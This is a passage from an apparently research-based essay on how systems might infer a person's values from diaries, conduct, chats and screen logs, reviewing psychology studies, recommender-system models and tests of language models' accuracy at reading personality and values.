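Besides misjudging what an experience will be like, Ines may come to care about different things, and people seem to underestimate this kind of change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than those ten years younger predicted, in their personalities, tastes and ratings of Schwartz's basic values. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform now.

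One objection is that people may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a survey that had followed one group of people for about a decade, and the change it measured was close to the change people remembered. They had no comparable check for values.

Another objection is that people who answer sensibly can still appear to have the illusion, for statistical reasons. Suppose that over ten years half of all people come to care one point more about tradition and the other half one point less, and nobody can tell in advance which group they will be in. Each person's best forecast is no change, but everyone changes by one point. A researcher who compared the sizes of the predicted and actual changes would conclude that people had underestimated how much they would change. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, since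 anyone who expected their taste to change, even without knowing how, should offer less for the ticket.

A diary kept for ten years avoids the first objection, because it doesn't rely on the writer's memory of who they used to be. If Ines wrote at 25 that she would never care about money, and her entries at 35 show that she does, a system can estimate how fast her values change. It would still have to rule out the possibility that only her choice of topics had changed.

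### Experiences that change the standard

*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) sets out the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that forecasting fails altogether for some choices. People facing a large decision, such as whether to have a child, imagine living through each outcome, judge how good it would be for them and choose the best. But they can't know what being a parent is like until they are one, so they can't imagine that outcome properly. Becoming a parent may also change what they care about most, so even if they could picture it accurately, they would be judging it by standards they may soon lose.

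Mathony and Messerli tested the argument against the studies that Levine and colleagues had pooled. They judged the event to be transformative in four of the usable studies and not in the other 44. People mispredicted their happiness by almost the same amount in both groups (0.71 and 0.70 standard deviations). They concluded that being transformative isn't what makes an experience hard to predict.

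Four studies are very few for that conclusion. The statistical test treats the 5,030 participants as the sample, but the size of the error varies a lot between studies, so a different set of four could easily have given a different average. The comparison also concerns how happy people will be, so it bears mainly on the first half of Paul's argument. A person can predict their happiness correctly and still be unable to say whether they should want to become someone who is happy in that way.

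The second half of the argument is a more serious problem for value learning. Suppose Ines writes at 30 that she doesn't want children because she values her independence. At 34 she has a daughter, and at 36 she writes that she has never been happier and can't think why independence seemed so important. A system that pairs the two entries would record a large forecasting error and correct her other forecasts to match. But she may have been right at 30 about what she valued then. Her standard changed between the two entries, so the difference doesn't measure a mistake.

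The system could treat the later entry as better informed, since only the older Ines has lived both ways. This works for predicting enjoyment but is less convincing for values, because people can also come to endorse what they have got used to. Someone who spends ten years in a ruthless company may sincerely approve of ruthlessness by the end, though their younger self didn't disapprove out of ignorance. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. A diary could provide some evidence of that, since people who want new experiences probably show it in many smaller choices before the large one.

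### When an old entry stops being evidence

If values changed at random and at a steady rate, an entry would become weaker evidence over time but never worthless. Suppose an entry raises the system's estimate that painting matters greatly to Ines from 50% to 90%, and that each year there is a 5% chance that this value is replaced by an unrelated one. After ten years, the chance that nothing has replaced it is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the estimate falls to 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.74. After twenty years it falls to 0.64. The estimate moves towards the population baseline, as it should when nothing recent is known about her.

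People's lives don't change at a steady rate, so an entry's age is a poor substitute for knowing what has happened since. An entry from the month before a birth, a religious conversion or a serious illness may be weaker evidence of what the writer values now than one followed by ten uneventful years. A system could sharply lower its confidence in old entries after such events and otherwise keep it steady. It shouldn't treat silence on a subject as a change of heart, because people stop writing about what they have settled.

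What a person does later is also ambiguous. If Ines hasn't painted for six years, she may have stopped caring, or she may still want to paint but have a small daughter and no spare room. An entry explaining that she has given it up is much stronger evidence that she has stopped caring than the gap itself. If she writes that she misses it, her entry from twelve years ago about wanting to paint still partly describes what she wants.

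An entry can also remain useful after the writer stops wanting what it describes. Ines may no longer care about the flat she longed for at 30, but if she recorded what she expected and how it turned out, comparing the two still helps to show how much she overestimates things. This assumes that her forecasting habits last longer than her wishes, which a long enough record could test.

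## When words and conduct disagree, which shows the value?

Ines often writes about painting in her diary, but she spends her evenings watching television. A system with both records could follow one of two simple rules, inferring her values either from what she does or from what she writes.

Economists usually favour conduct, an approach they call revealed preference. To spend an evening painting, Ines has to give up something else she could have done, a trade-off she can ignore when she writes that painting matters. People are also unreliable about their own habits, as the weak agreement between self-descriptions and sound recordings suggested. A careful defender of this approach would look beyond one evening to years of conduct, including whether she ever paid for a class or gave the television away.

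The definition of a value favours words over conduct because it depends on reflection, and a log of evenings contains none. Conduct depends on what tempts people and what they can afford as well as what they care about, and without a theory of how people make mistakes, it is consistent with any goal. A sentence such as "I'm wasting my evenings" can distinguish two people whose logs are identical. A careful defender of trusting words over conduct would discount boasts and passing moods, and rely on what Ines writes repeatedly when she has nobody to impress.

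### Desires that people resist

*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) measured how often people act against their own goals. For a week, 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg, most of them students, carried a device that signalled seven times a day. At each signal they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. They reported 7,827 desires, most often to eat, sleep or drink.

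Of these desires, 47% conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and people tried to resist 42%. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they did. These figures imply that people had tried to resist about 15% of the desires they acted on (0.42 × 0.17 ≈ 0.07 of all desires, out of 0.48). A system that assumed people approve of whatever they do would be wrong about roughly one in seven of these acts, by people's own account. The figures also imply that people hadn't tried to resist about a third of the desires they didn't act on. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people lacked the opportunity to act on these, though some may have done so after they reported.

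Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, break the same data down by type of desire. When people tried to resist using media, such as checking email or social networks, they gave in 42% of the time, the highest rate for any type. Phones and computers keep unusually detailed logs, so some of the conduct that is easiest to record is conduct people often try and fail to avoid.

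Sometimes the mistake is resisting the desire. Desires for sleep and leisure conflicted most with other goals, most commonly academic success and using time efficiently. People were also bad at resisting the desire to work. A student who fights off sleep to finish an essay may later think she should have gone to bed. Reports of conflict also depend on personality. Perfectionists felt more conflict about their desires, and people with a strong sense of entitlement felt less, although outside raters considered entitled people's desires, if anything, more problematic.

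A record of struggles can also miss the people who have organised their lives around a value. Participants who scored high on self-control reported fewer conflicts and resisted less often than others. *Beyond Resistance* (2026) cites this as evidence that such people aren't necessarily better at resisting in the moment. They seem to avoid temptation instead. If a man who wants to eat less sugar keeps no biscuits at home, a log of his evenings will show no biscuits and no resistance, because he made the choice that reflects his value earlier, at the supermarket.

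### Wanting, liking and wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such conflicts in the 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wishing not to want the drug. Frankfurt imagines an unwilling addict, who hates the craving but gives in to it, a willing addict, who is glad to have the craving, and a "wanton", who has no view about which desire he should act on. All three take the drug, so we can't tell them apart from a log of what they take.

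Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict identifies with the wish to stop, which seems to support trusting words over conduct. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, and that being about a desire doesn't give it any special authority. Suppose Ines wants to want to paint. She may think painting is worth doing, or she may envy a friend who paints. The envy might fade if she took time to think about it, but a system that always sided with the second-order desire would clear her calendar for painting in both cases.

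The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates wanting a reward, the pull towards it, from liking it, the pleasure of having it. Rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve beside it. But when experimenters put sugar in their mouths, they lick their lips as other rats do. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food but don't show more pleasure when they eat it. Berridge argues that in addiction wanting can grow while liking stays the same or falls.

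This differs from miswanting because the person may know they won't enjoy what they want. The columnist who couldn't resist scrolling through bad news knew that it brought only misery. Much of the evidence on dopamine comes from rodents, and applying it to phones is an extrapolation. But if people are similar, a log of conduct mainly measures wanting, prompts about enjoyment mainly measure liking, and neither measures endorsement. In Hofmann and colleagues' data, the strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with the person's goals, so a system couldn't identify what people approved of from what they wanted most.

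### Do questionnaire values predict behaviour?

Temptation might be a minor exception if people's stated values predicted most of what they did. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 703 people in Poland and asked how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, such as ironing or betting on sport. The researchers deliberately chose a list that was not designed with values in mind.

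Most of the correlations were weak. The strongest included tradition with saying a blessing at meals (0.36) and self-direction in thought with buying books (0.32). Keeping a diary correlated at 0.22 with self-direction in thought, so people who leave diaries for a system to read may have somewhat different values from people who don't.

When Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts that best matched each value, the average correlation between people's scores for the value and for the acts was 0.32. If both scores are normally distributed, then when two people differ on a value, the one who holds it more strongly also does more of the matching acts about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation would probably be lower in a new sample, because the researchers chose the ten acts using the same data.

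Recording more behaviour would help only up to a point. Suppose each act correlates at 0.15 with a value and at 0.15 with every other act. Ten acts combined would correlate with the value at 0.31 and a hundred at 0.38, but the correlation could never exceed 0.39, however many acts were recorded. This is because the acts share causes other than the value, such as income or having children, and adding more acts doesn't average these out.

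The weak correlations don't show that people ignore their values. The list included few acts at work and none that involved cooperation or conflict with other people, so it gave people little opportunity to show achievement or benevolence. People can also do the same thing for different reasons. In a second study, 374 people reported what they were doing seven times a day for a week, and how important each of nine values was to them at that moment. Their answers show how many values one activity can serve, though they don't test whether the questionnaire predicts behaviour, because they rated values only in the moment. Of the strongest links between exercise and a value, 20% were to being better than others, 18% to gaining some advantage, 15% to enjoyment and 13% to avoiding danger. Only three of the 17 most common kinds of activity clearly expressed a single value.

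One woman may run to win races while her neighbour runs to protect his heart. If such differences are common, the correlation between running and valuing achievement may be close to zero across the whole population, even though each runner is acting on their values. A system can't assume that an act reflects the same value in everyone. It would have to learn why each person runs, and their own words are an obvious place to start.

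Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, in *Values in Words* (2015), suggest that the questionnaire is part of the problem. They asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also completed a questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together, which produced 16 themes in the essays about values and 27 in the essays about behaviour. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.1 or more, positively or negatively, with 6 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the themes from the values essays correlated that strongly with 14.

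The researchers then applied the value themes to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users. The themes were related to many of the topics people posted about, while questionnaire scores, available for only 1,260 users, were related to far fewer.

Free writing evidently contains something the questionnaire leaves out, but this is weak evidence about conduct, because Boyd and colleagues didn't observe any. Someone who likes writing about their family will probably mention them in both essays. On Facebook, the researchers took both the values and the behaviour from the same posts. They removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but related words remained. Their results mostly show that what people write about their values agrees with the other things they write.

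### Motives that people may not know they have

The psychologist David McClelland argued instead that self-descriptions might predict behaviour poorly because people have two largely separate kinds of motive. Self-attributed motives are those people can describe when asked, and they guide deliberate choices, such as which course to take. Implicit motives, such as a need for achievement, power or close relationships, shape what people do spontaneously over many years, and people may be unaware of them. Psychologists measure implicit motives by asking people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures and then scoring the themes. A man who sincerely describes himself as unambitious might still include contests in every story.

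Software can do some of the slow work of scoring stories. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, used a dictionary of more than 1,000 words associated with the Schwartz values. When 150 people wrote stories about ambiguous pictures, the software's value scores had an average correlation of 0.01 with the writers' questionnaire answers. For two other groups, who wrote about episodes from their own lives, the average correlations were 0.07 and 0.12.

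McClelland's theory predicts a correlation near zero, but the correlation would also be near zero if counting words in invented stories measured nothing. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to check whether the scores predict something else, such as what the writers do over the following years. Also, the dictionary was designed to find values, which only partly overlap with McClelland's motives.

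Even a perfect measure of implicit motives wouldn't settle what someone values. If Ines's stories revealed a strong need for power, she might be as unhappy about it as the unwilling addict is about the craving. The finding could help a system predict how she would behave as a manager, but it wouldn't justify seeking power on her behalf.

### Feeds that learn from clicks

Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, learn from conduct on a very large scale. Most predict what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and show more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills the bowl when a guest finishes the potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have finished them while hoping someone would take the bowl away.

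Their model assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy, to show that things can go wrong even without greed. Each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and sees one item at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive side and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. After each item, the thoughtful side wants to continue with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, each item is worth *v* on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives:

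expected benefit of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user wants to be there, and the second covers the time when they have had enough but keep scrolling. The thoughtful side also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, four feeds would compare as follows:

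| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

The platform can't tell from the length of visits alone which feed is more interesting and which is more compulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only how compulsive its feed is, the version with the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. They don't conclude that compulsive content is always bad, since it may also be more enjoyable.

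The model assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the real ones, much as Evans and colleagues assumed that the pull of a nearby donut was a mistake. Even so, it suggests a better rule than trusting all conduct equally. People decide whether to open or delete an app when the next video is not yet in front of them. If someone watches for four hours a day and deletes the app on a Sunday morning, the deletion is also conduct, and it may be better evidence of what they value than the watching.

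*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared a real feed with what its users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each person. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. The researchers then showed users the tweets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

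Users rated the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The ranking also selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents. Twitter had found in its own experiments that this kind of ranking makes people spend longer on the site. Engagement and stated wishes therefore roughly agreed for tweets in general but conflicted for political tweets.

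Milli and colleagues also tried the opposite rule. From each user's roughly twenty tweets, they picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's ranking. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents that users would have welcomed. A quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent" is also far from a considered judgment, and a user who says no to every opposing view might, after some thought, want to hear a few.

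### Habit, money and time

A person can also act without inner conflict and still provide little evidence of their values. Suppose a man began driving to work when he had to drop his daughter at nursery, and he still drives now that she is at university. His log contains thousands of trips but perhaps only one decision, made for a reason that no longer applies. A system that counts every trip as a new choice will become far too confident that he prefers driving. If his car breaks down and he has to decide again, what he does that week may be better evidence than all his trips from the previous year.

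When people are short of money, their actions are stronger evidence of what they value, and their inaction is weaker evidence. Suppose that in a month when they can barely pay the rent, 30% of people who care a lot about a charity still give to it, and 2% of people who don't care much do. Someone who cares is then 15 times as likely to give as someone who doesn't, but someone who doesn't care is only 1.4 times as likely not to give (0.98/0.70). In a comfortable month, the figures might be 80% and 40%. Someone who cares would then be only twice as likely to give, and someone who doesn't would be three times as likely not to. A system that learned from purchases without knowing people's incomes might conclude that poor people value little besides food and rent.

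Lack of time has a similar effect. If a nurse with two free hours a week spends one of them in a choir, that hour is stronger evidence than the same hour from a retired person. The rest of her week may reflect her employer's priorities more than her own. In Skimina and colleagues' second study, people said that other people or circumstances had imposed 31% of what they were doing. The researchers left these acts out, assuming that they don't reflect a person's true values. An automatic log wouldn't show which acts were imposed, and even a person's own label can mislead. A woman who spends every evening with her sick father may say that circumstances imposed it, even though she may value nothing more.

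## How well do language models read values from personal text?

A language model can read a year of Ines's diary in seconds and fill in the values questionnaire as if it were her. Researchers have tested this mostly on personality and only recently on values. In both cases, a good guess about people in general is easy to mistake for knowledge of one person.

### A minute of diary a day

*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on diaries. Seven commercial models with no special training for the task ("zero-shot") scored more than 160 people on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores were based on either short daily video diaries or recordings of people saying whatever was on their minds. They agreed with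 people's own questionnaires at least as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, and the average of all the models agreed best. The scores also helped predict people's daily behaviour and mental health.

The comparison with friends is indirect. *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, suggests that AI may understand people better than those closest to them, but says the researchers didn't test this. They compared the models with levels of agreement that other studies had found among other people.

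A follow-up, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), used the video diaries to look for psychological problems. The researchers asked 108 people to spend about a minute each day describing its most significant event, including how they had behaved and felt. The average person recorded 15 entries of 120 words, or about 1,800 words in total. Six models rated each entry from 0 to 100 for five kinds of problem, such as negative emotion, withdrawal from others and antagonism. The participants also rated themselves for the same problems every day.

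Across people, the models' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.42 on average. At that level, the models would correctly identify the more withdrawn of two diarists about 64% of the time. They were worse at telling one person's worse days from their better ones, with a correlation of 0.28. Ringwald and colleagues compare the 0.42 with earlier estimates of 0.43 to 0.45 for agreement between people's self-reports and the judgments of others who know them.

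That is a strong result for 1,800 words, but the comparison probably overstates how well the models did. The diaries and self-ratings came from the same days, so a bad fortnight would have affected both. When Ringwald and colleagues instead used a questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation fell to 0.28.

The models also missed some of what people didn't mention. People the models rated as antagonistic were more agreeable and less narcissistic than people who rated themselves as antagonistic. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't mention their worst behaviour when they talk about their day, but will admit to it if asked directly.

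Other kinds of text have given weaker results. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored people's traits from their Facebook updates, and the scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences and concluded that the models were still limited. Longer passages didn't make the trait scores more accurate. However, the questionnaire used as the standard was rough, with only ten items for five traits.

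Editing by a language model may also make personal writing less informative. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that researchers identified people's traits less accurately from their writing after a language model edited it. If Ines lets an app polish her entries, the app may remove some of the clues that another model would use to infer her values.

A trait describes how a person tends to feel and behave, not what they consider important, so an untidy person may still admire order. The diary studies show that a short text can contain a lot of information about its writer, but they don't show that a model can tell which values the writer would endorse.

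### A month of chat with a bot

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) directly tested how well a language model could read people's values from their chats. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with Day, a bot that the researchers instructed to behave like a curious friend. The instructions didn't mention values. Participants talked about work, food, games and relationships, and sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the 57 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire on that person's behalf, giving a reason for each answer. The participants also filled in the questionnaire themselves.

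On the six-point scale, the model's answer matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Yun and colleagues found an overall rank correlation of about 0.58 between the two sets of scores for the nineteen values.

Participants also saw two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better, though they may have partly recognised their earlier answers. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread some of the questions, another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale, and a third said the model did best on the items he had found most ambiguous. The questionnaire was therefore not always more accurate than the model.

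In another test, the model answered questions in each participant's voice, including questions the participants had written themselves, such as what love meant to them. Participants rated how much each answer was "like me", from 1 to 6. On their own questions, answers based on a month of chats averaged 4.83, slightly above the 4.62 for answers based only on the person's nineteen questionnaire scores. Even answers based on random values averaged 3.70, partly because they were agreeable enough to suit almost anyone. The ratings also mix values with tone, since an answer could sound like the person while taking a position they didn't hold.

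Some of the model's mistakes came from treating a feeling or habit as a value. One woman told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model rated avoiding shame as extremely important to her (6), but she rated it 3 because she doesn't much care what other people think. One man enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react. The model rated his desire for power over people 5, but he rated it 2. In a third case, the model cited a cheap kebab as evidence that a participant didn't care about wealth.

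### When the model treats silence as indifference

A doctoral student rated himself 5 on the questionnaire item about whether it is important to him that his country is secure and stable. The model gave him 2 and explained, writing as him, that this was "not really something I think about". The topic had never come up in his chats. After reading the explanation, he began to agree with it.

The model had treated the person's silence on a subject as evidence of indifference. How much weight silence deserves depends on how likely the person would be to mention the subject if they cared about it. Suppose 70% of people care about national security, and 10% of them mention it in a month of casual chat, compared with 3% of everyone else. A month of silence then lowers the probability that someone cares only from 70% to 68%.

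For other subjects, silence is more informative. Suppose 30% of people are devout, and 80% of them would mention their faith in a month, compared with 10% of everyone else. If someone doesn't mention faith that month, the probability that they are devout falls from 30% to 9%. A system needs to know how often people talk about a subject before it can interpret their silence. According to Schwartz, values rarely enter awareness in everyday decisions, so the less informative kind of silence may be more common.

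The model can sometimes infer a person's view on a topic from related subjects. Another participant also rated national security 5. He hadn't discussed the topic directly, but the model gave the same answer, inferring his concern from his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. One correct inference doesn't show how often such inferences are right.

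A third participant rated caring for nature a 5, while the model gave her a 2. She thought the lower score was fair because she did little for the environment. If she would still say on reflection that nature matters greatly to her, the model's score fits her conduct but understates how much she values nature.

Yun and colleagues found that the model generally underestimated tradition and overestimated self-direction. Part of the reason could be that people rarely mention tradition, which also seldom came up in Koo and colleagues' chat logs. Koo and colleagues' model could skip a value, but a model that fills in Schwartz's questionnaire has to give a number. If a value never comes up, the best number is probably the one similar people usually give, with low confidence. That guess will often be close, but it doesn't show what this particular person values.

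### How well would the average answer do?

Yun and colleagues' correlation of 0.58 is higher than Ringwald and colleagues' 0.42, but the two measure different things. Ringwald and colleagues compared people on one kind of problem at a time, so a program that gave everyone the same score could not have produced a positive correlation. Yun and colleagues compared scores across nineteen values. Because most people rank values in a similar order, a program that gave everyone the average profile could get a high correlation without reading any chats.

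The correlation between the average profile and a person's own depends on how much of the variation in that person's scores comes from the shared order. If the shared order accounts for a third of the variation and personal differences for the rest, the correlation would be about √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. The true share for these 20 people could be larger or smaller. Yun and colleagues don't report this correlation, since their main aim was to study how people react to a model's account of their values.

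The percentages have the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 30% and 15% of people's answers fall on points 1 to 6 respectively. A program that always answered 5 would be exactly right 30% of the time and within one point 70% of the time. The model could therefore get its 30.1% and 63.6% without using any information about individuals.

Yun and colleagues also report a better test, weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, given how often the participants and the model used each rating.

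| Value | Model within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tolerance | 76% | 0.19 |
| Self-direction in thought | 75% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |

The model's ratings for self-direction in thought were usually within one point of participants' own, but they barely distinguished those who cared about it more from those who cared less. This is probably because nearly everyone rated it highly, and so did the model. People's answers to the three items for this value were also inconsistent with each other, which would have limited any reader's accuracy. For humility, the model was within one point less often but better at distinguishing which participants valued it more.

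The average kappa across the nineteen values is 0.25. The model therefore seems to have learned something about individuals, but less than the 0.58 suggests. Even 0.25 may be slightly too high, because some items for a value are more popular than others, and a model can learn which ones are popular without learning anything about the person.

Researchers could check this by comparing each profile the model produced with the questionnaires of the other 19 participants. If one woman's profile matched the others' answers as well as it matched hers, it would contain nothing specific to her. Comparing the profile with one of opposite values, as Yun and colleagues also did, is a much weaker test. Most people rank values in a similar order, so the opposite of one person's values would look wrong to almost anyone.

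Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding comparison for personality in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. A digital twin is a model that uses one person's data to answer as that person would. The researchers had four models answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users, first with an average of 867 words of that user's posts and then without any posts.

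When the models answered one item at a time, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.58 without them. Two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, had an error of only 0.47 without the posts. The posts helped a lot in a few cases. For example, they cut Llama's error for agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once. But the improvement wasn't consistent across traits and models.

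Guessing near the middle works well because most people score near the middle. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, a program that guesses the average for everyone will be off by 0.56 points on average (0.7 × √(2/π)). A program that draws a random score from the same curve will be off by 0.79 on average. Di Cursi and colleagues mainly compare the models with random draws, which are easier to beat than the average. Some models beat random draws without seeing any posts.

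A low average error can also hide large errors for unusual people. GPT-4 was wrong by about 0.2 points for the quarter of users with the highest openness, but by about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, and GPT-4 apparently treated most people as open to new experiences. An advocate with the same weakness would represent typical owners well but fail those with unusual values, who have the most to gain from a personal model.

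When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 more text from the six longest sets of posts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same. Reading the posts was only part of the difficulty, because when the models were given a user's actual trait scores instead, only GPT-4 turned them into convincing answers, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models are small, so current models may do better. Ringwald and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-5, and averaged their ratings.

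An earlier benchmark, IndieValueCatalog, gave models some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, written as statements, and asked them to predict the person's other answers. It did not require them to interpret everyday writing. Leading models in 2024 were right 55 to 65% of the time. This result, too, means little unless we know how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. The same problem affects newer digital twins built from survey answers.

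### Readers see different values in the same text

Even a model that ignored the average and used only the text would need to infer which values the text expresses, and people often disagree about this. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, collected ratings of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 Americans. After brief training, each person rated 30 posts for how strongly they expressed each of the nineteen Schwartz values. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Raters agreed that it expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

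The average rank correlation between two readers of the same post was only 0.20. This understates their agreement, because most posts express few values and small differences can change the ranking a lot. If each reader saw a single, different value in a post, the correlation would be slightly negative even though they agreed that the other seventeen were absent. But some of the disagreement was systematic. For eight of the values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly readers held the value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read.

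Without further training, GPT-4o's correlation with individual readers was 0.165, slightly lower than the readers' correlation with each other. It rose to 0.294 after the researchers trained the model on 600 posts that readers had rated most consistently, and to 0.334 when they also used each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions to predict how that reader would interpret a post.

People therefore agreed with the trained model more than with another person, partly because the model learned from average ratings, in which individual quirks tend to cancel out. Individual readers also agreed more with the average of the other readers (0.26) than with any one of them. A model trained this way is a good guide to how people will interpret a text, which is useful for ranking a social media feed.

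A system that learns values from a diary has to infer what the text shows about its writer. Epstein and colleagues personalised their predictions to the reader, and didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they had meant. Ines might write "I finally told him no" and mean only that she was too tired to work on Saturday. A colleague could see a wish for power in it, and her sister could see self-direction. A model trained on both of their ratings would probably predict some of each.

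## What do screen logs, wearable cameras and answer histories add?

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has access only to what its user chose to type. If Ines never mentions painting, the chatbot can't learn that she spends her lunch breaks comparing easels. Software that records her screen could capture that, and a camera on her chest could film her while she paints. But a year of screenshots or video is too much for a person to review, so language models have to determine what can be inferred from it about her.

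### Statements drawn from screenshots

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a program that turns whatever appears on someone's computer into a list of short statements about them, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. They call this list a General User Model. The program builds it in five steps:

1. When the person types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot. A model that can read images transcribes it and describes what the person is doing.
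2. A filter blocks material the person would probably not want to share, such as a banking password, judging by what they have shared before.
3. A language model reasons about what the observation suggests and writes a statement. It also rates its confidence and estimates how soon the statement will go out of date. "Is a PhD student" stays true for longer than "is eating ice cream".
4. The program searches the list for related statements, favouring recent ones, and a model sorts them into identical, similar and unrelated.
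5. The model rewrites similar statements to fit the new evidence and rates its confidence again. Contradictory evidence can lower the rating.

In one of the paper's examples, the list contains the statement, with a confidence of 0.6, that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sends ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the program produces a second statement with the same confidence. It then combines the two into the statement that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 1.0. The evidence shows that the user often looks at recipes, but "distracted" adds a theory of error, in which the user wants to write and the recipes are a lapse. Someone who makes ice cream as a hobby might not consider the recipes a distraction.

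To test the program, 18 people gave it their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They accepted 76%, including every statement with the maximum confidence. A version that couldn't retrieve or revise earlier statements did almost as well (74%), although participants preferred the full version when they compared the two.

Shaikh and colleagues also consider the confidence ratings well calibrated, meaning that statements rated 0.7 should be true about 70% of the time. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The program scored 0.17, but rating every statement 0.76, the share that were true, would have scored almost as well (0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18). In a second test, the program monitored five people's screens for five days. They accepted 79% of its statements, but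 its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that rating everything 0.5 would have scored. The errors came mostly from too little confidence, which is safer than too much, but an advocate still couldn't use most of these ratings to decide how far to rely on a statement.

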